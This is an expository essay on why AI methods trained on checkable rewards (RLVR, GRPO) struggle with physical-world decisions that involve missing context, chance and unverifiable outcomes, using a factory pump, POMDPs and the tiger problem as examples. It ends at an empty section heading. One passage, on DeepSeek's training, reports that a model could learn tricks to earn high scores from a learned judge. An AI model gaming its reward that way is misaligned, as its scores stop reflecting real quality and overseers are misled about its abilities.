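# AI decisions in the physical world: missing context, irreducible uncertainty and rewards that cannot be verified

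## What the requirement says and how AI learned code and mathematics

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly choose actions with effects outside a computer, such as gripping a part with a robot arm, braking a car, ordering stock for a shop or recommending a dose of a drug. These choices differ from exam questions because some of the relevant facts are missing, the outcome depends partly on chance, and often nobody can establish afterwards whether the choice was right. The requirement is that an AI system acting in the physical world decide well even when it lacks context, when chance plays a part, and when nobody can check the reward, which is the score a learning system receives for an attempt.

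People who state the requirement usually argue that AI systems became very good at mathematics and programming largely by practising on problems that a computer can mark. Decisions in the physical world can seldom be marked this way, so they conclude that the same methods will not work there. To judge this argument, we need to know what those methods need, and it helps to compare that with an example of a physical decision.

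### The pump

Suppose that on a Tuesday a maintenance system in a factory detects an odd vibration in the pump that feeds a production line. If the system stops the line now, the plant will certainly lose some hours of output. It can instead let the pump run until the weekend, when the line is idle anyway and a repair costs little. But if the pump fails before then, the line will be down for longer, and the motor may be ruined too.

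The system does not have the pump's service record. A mechanic may have fitted a new bearing last month, in which case the noise could be harmless, or nobody may have opened the pump for six years. The record would help, but it could not show for certain whether the pump will last, because failure is partly random. One pump may run until Saturday while another, equally worn, seizes on Thursday. If the system stops the line, nobody ever learns whether the pump would have failed. The mechanic who opens it may well find a worn bearing, but worn bearings often run for days, so finding one would not answer the question.

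Now suppose the plant's staff want to train the system to make this decision better. They can record the hours of output lost to a stop but not whether it prevented a breakdown, so they can't use the records to tell a wise stop from a needless one.

### Learning from answers a computer can mark

In mathematics, answers are easy to score. Reinforcement learning is a general method for improving a policy, the rule that turns what a system has observed into an action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the response as the action, with the policy giving a probability for every possible response. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the reward, is a rollout. A verifier is an automatic procedure that checks whether the attempt is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to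 Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples by field: proof-checking software such as Lean for mathematics, unit tests for code (short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right one), a database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for games.

Training a model on its own attempts, scored by a verifier, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, though others had already used the idea to improve models' mathematical skill. The usual practice until then was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. RLVR replaces the second model with a verification function and keeps the rest of the procedure.

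A well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose training Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It went like this:

1. The trainers took a model that had learned to predict text and drew 32 questions for it.
2. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each question, 512 in all. The attempts differed because the model picks each next word at random, according to its own probabilities.
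3. A program marked every attempt. For a mathematics problem it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place, with the known answer. For a programming problem it compiled the code and ran it against test cases. A second score, of equal weight, rewarded the required layout.
4. An update made the attempts that had scored above the average for their question more probable, and the others less probable. A cap limited how far any one update could push, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.
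5. The trainers drew new questions and went round again.

They repeated this cycle 10,400 times, making about 5.3 million attempts on some 208,000 questions. Training at this stage used no worked solutions, and the score did not depend on how the model reasoned. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils, the model's rate of correct first answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it also began to write longer solutions, recheck its steps and try a second method when the first went wrong.

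Other laboratories adopted the method quickly. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end review, quoted by Willison (2025), that RLVR had become the major new stage of training in 2025. By late 2026 the strongest systems could do much harder work than school contest problems. They were proving theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

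### One update, worked through

The model learns in the fourth step. DeepSeek's rule for this step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), called "group" because it compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem.

Say the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The verifier gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to each wrong one, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean:

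- each correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The update then adjusts the probability of every word in an attempt in proportion to the attempt's advantage. It strongly raises the probability of the words in the two correct attempts and more weakly lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones, and the eight advantages add up to zero. A false step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and only repetition over many attempts distinguishes them.

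This is the simplest form of the rule. GRPO as Guo and colleagues used it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Here the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed leaving out the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains why one might leave it out. When a group splits seven to one, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the influence of problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

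If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Eight successes teach it nothing either. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a wasted group. For a model that solves the problem with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, it is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

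A model that succeeds one time in twenty wastes about 66% of its groups of eight attempts, while one that succeeds half the time wastes under 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a fairly small model, and found that 44% of the problems would yield no learning with groups of eight. With groups of 64, the figure fell to 17%. The model would learn nothing from about 11% of the problems at any group size, because in 64 recorded attempts it had solved them either every time or never.

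So the method needs mixed results on the same problem. Trainers get them by choosing problems of the right difficulty and making more attempts, which require little besides computing time. In a factory, a decision about a particular pump with a particular vibration on a particular day allows only one attempt. In a group of one, the mean equals the reward, so the advantage is zero whatever the outcome.

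That last point is a limit of GRPO, not of reinforcement learning in general. Some older rules compare an attempt with a learned estimate of how such situations usually turn out, and a system trained that way could learn from single attempts on many different pumps. But it would still have to learn what happens when a vibrating pump is left running, and a careful plant seldom leaves one running.

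### Which tasks suit the method

Karpathy had earlier framed the matter in terms of how far an AI can practise something. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced in November, Karpathy named three conditions for practice. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, efficient, so that the system can make a great many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt.

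A fuller account comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei begins with the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. For other tasks the gap runs the opposite way: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and it would take years to find out whether the diet does people good. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. How verifiable a task is depends on five properties:

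1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse. Where the check only gives pass or fail, averaging over many examples can supply the ranking.

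Wei treats these properties as changeable. Checking code by reading it is slow, but if someone writes good test cases beforehand, every later check is quick. An answer key has the same effect. Much of the preparation for RLVR consists of writing tests and answer keys like these. To that extent, the law is guidance as well as a forecast, since training can begin once someone finds a way to make the task checkable.

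As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all the popular tests of AI from the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. One objection is that researchers tend to pick tests that are easy to mark. Wei also argues that the law should hold because a neural network learns by making small corrections, and fast, reliable checks allow many corrections with a lot of information in each. On this view, faster iteration explains why progress in the digital world is so far ahead of progress in the physical one.

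DeepSeek's experience fits that explanation, even within programming. Tests on whole software projects took so long to run that Guo and colleagues did little large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks, and their finished model, DeepSeek-R1, was not much better at them than its predecessor. They expected better engineering to solve the problem, for instance by letting the slow tests run while training continued. Given what AI systems now do in software, slow tests were evidently an obstacle that money and ingenuity could overcome. For writing, they had no reliable scoring rule, and the model could learn tricks that earned high scores from a learned judge, so they used that kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of training. They left open the problem of extending the method to tasks without a reliable reward.

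The people who build these systems disagree about how serious that problem is, and some are unsure themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei put the chance of AI reaching the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. About half of his remaining doubt concerned events such as an invasion of Taiwan or turmoil inside the companies. The rest was a little "fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He had almost no doubt about programming.

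Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalize, since people get good at things with or without a clear score. Amodei answered that he was "almost certain" of a path to unverifiable tasks too, because training on verifiable tasks was already improving performance on unverifiable ones. In the bad case he described, AI would master everything verifiable and much of that skill would transfer to other tasks, but not to all of them.

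Amodei gave no measurements of this spread in the conversation, and Anthropic sells the models in question, so an outsider can probably learn more from his admitted doubt than from his confidence. The examples are also easier to verify than the pump decision. It may be slow and expensive to find out whether a spacecraft reaches Mars or a supposed discovery works in other laboratories, but people do eventually find out. No amount of waiting will show whether stopping the production line was the right decision.

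### What the method takes for granted

Besides the check, RLVR relies on two conditions that appear on neither Karpathy's list nor Wei's, perhaps because exercises meet them automatically.

One is a complete problem statement. A competition problem contains everything a solver needs, apart from general knowledge the solver can be expected to have. When an attempt fails, the reasoning is at fault, and the training update corrects it. The maintenance system could reason perfectly from the vibration and still choose badly, because the fact it needed was in a file it was never given.

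The other is that failed attempts do no harm. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got more than four in five contest problems wrong at the start of its training, and its mistakes wasted only computing time. A plant that trained its maintenance system the same way would have to let many pumps run until they broke.

Karpathy does list restarts, and mathematics allows them fully because an attempt doesn't change the question. The seventeenth attempt starts from the same place as the first. But running the pump for another day wears it, so Wednesday's decision is a new one, about a more worn pump.

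Finally, the check has to be immediate and accurate. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast real events, observes that RLVR succeeded on short tasks with immediate feedback, which make it easier to tell what earned the reward. Accuracy is a matter of degree even in programming. Code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts as the only way a verifiable reward can mislead. The remedy is to write more tests. The plant has no equivalent remedy, because further inspection of a pump on the workbench cannot show how it would have run during the week it was switched off.

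Engineers had described most of these difficulties before language models learned mathematics by this route. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, asked why a method that had produced superhuman players of simulated games was making so little headway in industry. Their answer was that in a simulator data is practically unlimited, bad actions have no consequences and the rules are clean, while real systems are noisy, change over time, cost money to run and rarely have a good simulator. They broke this down into nine challenges:

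- learning from fixed logs of what an earlier controller did
- learning on the real system from few samples
- handling very large numbers of possible situations and actions
- respecting safety limits, during learning as well as afterwards
- acting when part of the system's state is out of sight, or when the system changes or behaves randomly
- working towards goals that the owners have not fully specified, or that conflict
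- explaining decisions to the people who run the system
- deciding as fast as the system demands
- coping with delays in sensors, in machinery or in the reward itself

Several of these are ordinary engineering problems. An AI system in late 2026 can explain a maintenance decision in fluent English, though the explanation may not be a good one, and decisions about a pump don't have to be made within milliseconds. The first item is closer to the central problem. A plant's logs record what happened after the action that somebody took. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the more a new policy differs from the old one, the harder it is to estimate how it would have performed, and that violations of safety limits are likely to be very rare in such logs. If the old rule was to stop at every strange noise, the logs contain many stops and almost no failures to learn from.

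The group then tested the challenges on its list in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). They built every challenge except explanation into simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, and trained two of the best learning algorithms of the day on them. The algorithms did well on the original tasks but failed quickly when even mild forms of the challenges were added. This is good evidence that the challenges impair learning. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because those algorithms started with no prior knowledge, whereas a large model in 2026 has been trained on a great deal of text about pumps before it is given a recording of one.

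An AI cannot learn the condition of a particular machine by reading, though. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues illustrate the fifth challenge with wear in motors and joints and deposits in pipes, which sensors usually do not measure, and with a pump that slowly loses efficiency. A controller without measurements of the wear has no data to explain why the machine responds differently from one month to the next.

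## Missing context: deciding without the facts that matter

An AI system can lack context in at least three ways. Designers may know that a variable exists but have no sensor that measures it, as with wear inside a motor, which has a definite value. A person may give an instruction that leaves out what they want, as when someone tells a household robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter. Or the outcome may depend on something the system doesn't represent at all, so it neither measures it nor asks about it. Theory is most useful for the first case, and the same theory also helps explain what goes wrong in the other two.

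### A known variable that nobody can see

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step, the decision-maker knows the current state of the world but may not know what an action will do to it. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that gives the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, and a reward for each action in each state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker gets only an observation *o* instead of the state itself. An observation function *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) gives the probability of that observation after action *a* leads to state *s′*.

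Control engineers worked with such models from the 1960s. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set them out for AI researchers, starting with a robot that has a map of an office building but can't be sure which corridor it is in. If the robot acted on its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, so it needs a memory. The memory is a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world given everything observed so far. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in state *s′* is

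*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum gives the probability of *s′* before the observation arrives. The factor *O* raises or lowers it according to how well the observation fits *s′*, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the robot has a correctly computed belief state, a full record of earlier actions and observations would not help it choose better.

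A robot's belief about where it is also changes when it fails to see what it is looking for. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three with equal probability. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If it tries to move east and does not find the goal, the probability that it is on the westernmost square falls from 33% to 10%, and the probability for each of the second and fourth squares rises to 45%. If it tries again and still does not find the goal, the probability that it is on the easternmost square rises to 74%.

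### The tiger problem

The best-known POMDP has only two states. A player faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The player gets a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also listen, for a penalty of 1, but hears the tiger on the correct side only 85% of the time.

At the start each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Suppose the player listens and hears the tiger on the left. The formula gives a probability of 0.85 that it is there, and opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second listen agrees, the probability becomes 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening is worth about +6.7. A sound from the left and a sound from the right cancel out, so all that matters is how far one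 side leads:

| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Value of opening the other door, before listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

A system that acted on the most probable state would open a door after listening once, and would lose on average. Opening a door has a positive expected value only when the probability that it is the right one is above 100/110, about 91%.

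In the full version of the game, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues. Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best rule is to listen until one side leads by two. That takes 2.7 listens on average and gives a net reward of about 4 per round. If the game ended after one door, a lead of three would be better, with a net reward of about 5.2, but in the repeated game the extra listening delays the next prize. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. Reaching it takes about 15 listens on average, and the penalties for them add up to more than the prize. The player listens anyway because the game has no exit and a blind guess loses 45 on average.

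The value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus that of the best decision made without it. Opening a door at once has an expected score of −45. Listening once first raises that to −6.5, a gain of 38.5, before the 1 point deducted for listening. Knowing for certain where the tiger is would be worth 55, so no player should give up more than 55 points for any amount of listening.

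The second listen is worth exactly zero if the player must open a door straight after it. The two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and opening is then worth +6.7. When they disagree, the player is back to a blind guess worth −45, so the average is again −6.5. Agreement confirms a door the player would have opened anyway, and disagreement leaves both doors equally likely. The second listen becomes valuable only if the player may go on listening when the sounds disagree. Information is worth something when it can lead to a better action, and that action may be gathering more information.

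In a POMDP, gathering information and doing the task are the same kind of action. If the office robot stops to ask for directions, it uses up time. If it drives on, it may crash and so learn that the corridor is a dead end. The same calculation covers both options, so a system that could solve its POMDP would be able to determine when to look things up and when to continue with the task.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

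Solving a POMDP exactly is very hard. A four-step plan for the tiger problem must specify a first action and an action for every sequence of sounds that might follow, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices. With three possible actions for each choice, there are about 14 million four-step plans and about 618 trillion five-step plans. Good algorithms discard most of these early, but the one Kaelbling and colleagues proposed still became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

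Better algorithms can't remove the difficulty altogether. When the state is visible, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. But Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that the problem is undecidable when the state is hidden and the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm can find the best policy for every such POMDP. Limiting the policy's memory makes the problem decidable, but the best policy may need more memory than the limit allows.

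These results concern exact solutions to the worst cases, and people have still found good approximate ones. Kaelbling and colleagues had a very good policy for a hallway problem with 89 states, and later methods handle problems with millions of states by sampling the beliefs that a system is likely to reach. The best policy for the tiger problem is also tiny, since it only has to track how many more times the tiger has been heard behind one door than the other. A language model chooses each action based on everything in its context, so it has the kind of memory that a POMDP requires.

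The theory also assumes a complete and correct model of the world, which is a more serious limit for physical decisions. Someone has to supply the list of states, the probabilities and the rewards. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass could be anywhere between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Without evidence about which values are more likely, they see no justification for assigning probabilities. One alternative is to choose the policy that does best in the worst case. A tiger player who knew only that listening gave the right answer between 65% and 85% of the time would then plan for 65% and wait for a lead of five. This is safe, but slow if the player's hearing is good.

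### Noticing that an instruction is incomplete

When another person knows the missing fact, the obvious way to get it is to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can tell what to ask. Each problem lacks exactly one necessary fact. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many she has now. It is given a list of possible questions and must choose one whose answer would make the problem solvable, in this case how many eggs Janet had at the start.

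The test has 1,150 logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits, 7,500 planning problems about stacking blocks whose starting positions are partly unknown, and school mathematics problems in words and in equations. In some of the planning problems, the shortest plan is the same whatever the unknown position turns out to be. The right choice there is to ask nothing, since the answer would have no value. The models came from 2024 and early 2025. Their accuracy, without examples or prompts to reason step by step, was as follows:

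| | Logic | Planning | Mathematics, equations | Mathematics, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 95% | 91% |
| Conventional search, ten steps deep | 99.8% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The logic and planning problems offered around 40 choices each, so most of these scores are far above chance. But a simple search program did much better, so the problems weren't hard because of the amount of computing they required.

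Li and colleagues then checked whether the models had simply failed at the underlying reasoning by restoring the missing fact and having them solve the completed problems. Gemini solved at least one completed version of every logic puzzle, but had picked the right question for only 37% of them. On planning, its score rose from 47% to 54% when counting only the problems it could solve. Solving a problem and recognizing what information it lacks appear to be partly separate skills.

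The models were even worse at saying when they could not answer. In another test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" when a fact was missing. Of all the planning problems, 41.8% were incomplete, but Gemini replied "not sure" to only 1.4%, Claude to 4.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to 0.7%. The models did better on logic problems. Those that were good at noticing that a fact was missing were only slightly better at identifying which one, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29. Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that training on human preferences makes models overconfident. Training only on complete problems may also contribute, because the model is never rewarded for declining to answer.

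Laboratories have long since replaced these models, so the scores are poor evidence of what AI can do in late 2026. The design of the test may matter more now. Anyone can create a test question by deleting a fact from a solved problem, and a program can check whether the model chose the right question to ask. By Wei's reasoning, models can therefore be trained to ask for missing facts in the same way they are trained to do mathematics.

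The method is hard to extend to tasks that depend on personal preference, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out because they have no single right question. In their setup, asking a question also carries no penalty and always gets a correct answer. A real assistant has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption, and the person may not know the answer.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a robot to decide when to ask a person for help, such as when it must choose between a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists a few possible next steps and gives each a probability. Beforehand, the designers run the model on situations where they know the right step, and find a cut-off such that the steps above it include the right one in, say, 85% of cases. The robot then acts if a single step passes the cut-off, and asks a person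 if several do. Setting a target higher than 85% makes the robot ask more often.

This gives a statistical guarantee, unlike a model's own statement of confidence, but the guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those in the calibration set. The cut-off also depends only on probability, so the robot is as ready to guess which bowl to microwave, when one is metal, as which of two apples to fetch. If it calculated the value of information, it would ask about the bowl sooner, because microwaving the wrong bowl does more damage than fetching the wrong apple.

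### Factors outside the system's picture

Asking and looking both require the system to know roughly what it lacks. Suppose the house in the tiger problem has a loudspeaker behind the left-hand door that plays a recorded growl, and the player has never considered this possibility. After hearing two growls from the left, the player is 97% sure the tiger is there and opens the right-hand door. The growls carried no information about where the tiger was, so the expected reward was still −45. More listening would have made matters worse, because five growls from the left would have made the player 99.98% sure without providing any information.

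Under the belief formula, if a state has zero probability and cannot arise from any state the player considers possible, no observation will ever raise its probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the problem of realizability, meaning that the agent's hypotheses may not include the real world. The essay argues that such an agent can't solve the problem by listing every possibility, because an exact model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail and so could not fit inside the agent.

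A system can sometimes tell that something is wrong without knowing what. Even if the tiger is on the left, a player whose hearing is right 85% of the time would hear twenty growls in a row from the left only about 4% of the time. A player who noticed such a run would have reason to distrust the sounds and perhaps call someone. But this check works only if the unknown factor makes the observations look unusual, so it would miss a loudspeaker that imitated the usual rate of errors.

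The researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton have made a similar general claim, the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises a talk in which Javed argues that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best policy "even in the limit of infinite data". Its knowledge is always an approximation, and the best approximation changes as the agent moves into new circumstances. Javed concludes that promising systems will be those that use little computation and never stop learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) adds that the world looks complex and changeable to an agent of limited capacity, so the agent must keep discarding old information to make room for new.

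Making an agent bigger does not let it observe its whole world, according to a proof by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the world as a very large computation and the agent as a small program running inside it, as a pattern can compute inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a local rule. They prove that, from the agent's position, such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with infinitely many states, however large the agent is.

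The proof shows that something will always be hidden, but not that the hidden part matters to any particular decision. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent that stops learning falls short, but they measure success by "interactivity", which a pump controller doesn't need. Interactivity is roughly how far an agent's behaviour keeps growing more complex while staying predictable from its own past.

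### How much a good decision needs to know

The natural reply to the big world hypothesis is that a policy needs only the facts relevant to its choices. The tiger player does not need to know the tiger's age or the colour of the wallpaper. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses this idea to develop a theory of efficient learning for agents that act on a compact internal summary in a world far more complex than they are, such as the World Wide Web seen through a terminal. The theory does not assume that the world ever resets, as it does between exam problems.

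*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that the best policy for a world provides *n* log *m* bits of information about that world, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions available in each. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. A full model of the same world would need about four million transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. So a policy can be excellent and still contain very little information about how its world works. However, the figure grows in proportion to the number of states, and it applies to one fixed goal.

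An agent with many goals can safely ignore fewer facts than an agent with one. *General agents need world models* (2025) shows that one can recover a model of the world from an agent's policy and goals. On this argument, an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals must have learned how its world works, even if its designers didn't give it a separate model. The case for ignoring most facts is therefore strongest for narrow jobs, such as a thermostat's. A household robot that takes any request can't tell in advance which facts it can safely ignore.

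Even in a narrow job, somebody has to work out which facts are relevant. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes this an explicit part of an agent's design. An agent with limited memory can't seek or keep everything, so its designer chooses a "learning target" to prioritize what it seeks and a simplified stand-in for the environment to prioritize what it keeps. If the designer leaves out a fact that matters, nothing in the design directs the agent to look for it. A designer might try to avoid this choice by having the system copy people who already know what matters.

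### Copying an expert who saw more

Imitating an expert causes problems when the expert had facts that the learner lacks. Suppose an expert can see through a window which door the tiger is behind. The expert never listens, always opens the safe door, and earns 10 every time. A learner without that view is trained on records of the expert's actions, in which the expert opened each door half the time. If it copies the expert faithfully, it will pick a door at random without listening first, and average −45 per round.

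*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes a further error in models that learn by predicting sequences of actions and observations. In the training records, the expert always opened the safe door, so an expert opening the left-hand door showed that the tiger was on the right. If the model opens the left-hand door itself and keeps predicting as it did in training, it will treat its own choice as the same kind of evidence and become certain of a prize. The correct probability is still one half, because the model's choice did not depend on where the tiger was. Ortega and colleagues call these errors delusions. They can build up in a longer task, because the model treats each of its own guesses as if an informed expert had made it.

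In principle, a learner can solve this problem by treating its own actions as interventions, which change the world but are not themselves evidence about its hidden causes. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach this if the expert also indicates the right action in situations the learner brought about. Ordinary records lack this feedback because they contain only situations the expert brought about.

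Extra information can also lead a learner to infer false causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the system drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to brake for a pedestrian. Without the dashboard in the video, it would have had to learn when to brake from the road. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games, where showing the player's previous action on the screen made systems trained to imitate the player perform worse.

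In both cases the record shows what occurred together but not what caused what. De Haan and colleagues resolve this by letting the learner act, or by asking the expert about selected situations, and then discarding the explanations that fail. Reinforcement learning on the system's own attempts has a similar effect. A tiger player that practised for itself would soon find that guessing is disastrous and that listening first works better, though on a real machine each such discovery can involve breaking something.

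### When too little training hides the world

A system can lack context even when it sees everything in front of it. Suppose a robot has learned to open twenty doors by memorising which to push and which to pull. It comes to a new door, in full view of its camera, that looks 70% likely to open with a push. The robot's training rewarded it for getting the door right on the first try, so it pushes, and when nothing happens it sees the same door and pushes again. It never opens the 30% of such doors that need a pull. Pushing once and then pulling if that fails would open every door, with an average of 0.3 failed attempts, but the robot never needed to do this on the doors it had memorised.

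Ghosh and colleagues (2021) give the general explanation in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. Limited training data is compatible with many possible worlds, and the system can't tell which one it is in. The real world's identity is then a hidden variable, so a problem that was fully observable in training becomes a POMDP in use. They call it an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and more data would remove it. Badings and colleagues describe how to construct the matching POMDP for any finite set of possible worlds, by numbering the worlds and adding the number to the state as a variable the system can't observe.

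A policy can therefore be perfect on its training problems and still behave badly on new ones, even if it has learned everything it can from its data. The best behaviour on a new problem may include trying things, remembering what failed and changing course, none of which earns any reward on problems the policy has already learned to solve. Ghosh and colleagues suggest training several policies on different parts of the data, so that disagreement between them shows where the data leaves the best action uncertain.

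Training on far more doors also helps, and a model that has learned from a large part of the internet starts with fewer possibilities to tell apart. A company can collect the examples it still needs for a common object such as a door. This is harder for a machine when the factory owns only two and neither has failed yet.

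## Irreducible uncertainty: when a good decision can turn out badly

Suppose the factory did have service histories and vibration recordings for thousands of pumps like its own. Its maintenance system could then estimate quite accurately what share of pumps in this condition fail within four days, but it still could not predict whether this pump would be one of them.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or better reasoning could remove. Irreducible uncertainty, which most of the literature calls aleatoric, remains even after the best use of all obtainable information. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on making models recognize what they don't know, gives the example of a gambler choosing among roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. That ignorance is epistemic because enough spins would reveal the odds on every wheel, but the result of the next spin would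 still be unpredictable.

Chance and ignorance can also combine. Badings and colleagues describe systems in which an event happens by chance and the engineers know only that its probability lies within a certain range.

### A covered coin, a storm and a bearing

Suppose someone tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. Before the toss, the uncertainty looked irreducible. Now the coin has landed, and anyone who lifts the hand will see the result. But a person who has to bet before the hand lifts should still give heads a probability of one half, and thinking more about coins won't improve that estimate. The bettor only needs to know whether they can look first and what looking would require.

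Weather is harder to classify. The basic equations of the atmosphere are deterministic, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is unreliable. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, count this unresolved chaos as aleatoric uncertainty and the imperfections of their own model, which come from limited training data, as epistemic. Their results suggest that people can easily mistake ignorance for chaos. Specialized hurricane models simulate a storm on a very fine grid because meteorologists thought this was necessary to predict its strength. The new AI model uses far coarser data and predicts strength better than the leading specialized model, so the coarse data held information that nobody had known how to extract.

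Suppose the plant has records of 100 pumps with this vibration, and 10 of them failed within four days. If the plant measures only vibration, the chance of failure is about 10%, and thinking harder about the vibration may not change that. Then a mechanic tests stored oil samples for metal particles. Of the 100 pumps, 20 had metal in the oil, and 8 of those failed. Of the 80 with clean oil, 2 failed. The chance of failure is now 40% for a pump with metal in its oil and 2.5% for a pump with clean oil, although nothing about the bearings has changed.

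More generally, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that people can in practice reduce aleatoric uncertainty by measuring additional features. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a new feature can separate cases that used to overlap, but it also spreads the same data over more combinations of features, which raises epistemic uncertainty. The plant's 40%, for example, is based on only 20 pumps, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

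### Objections to the distinction

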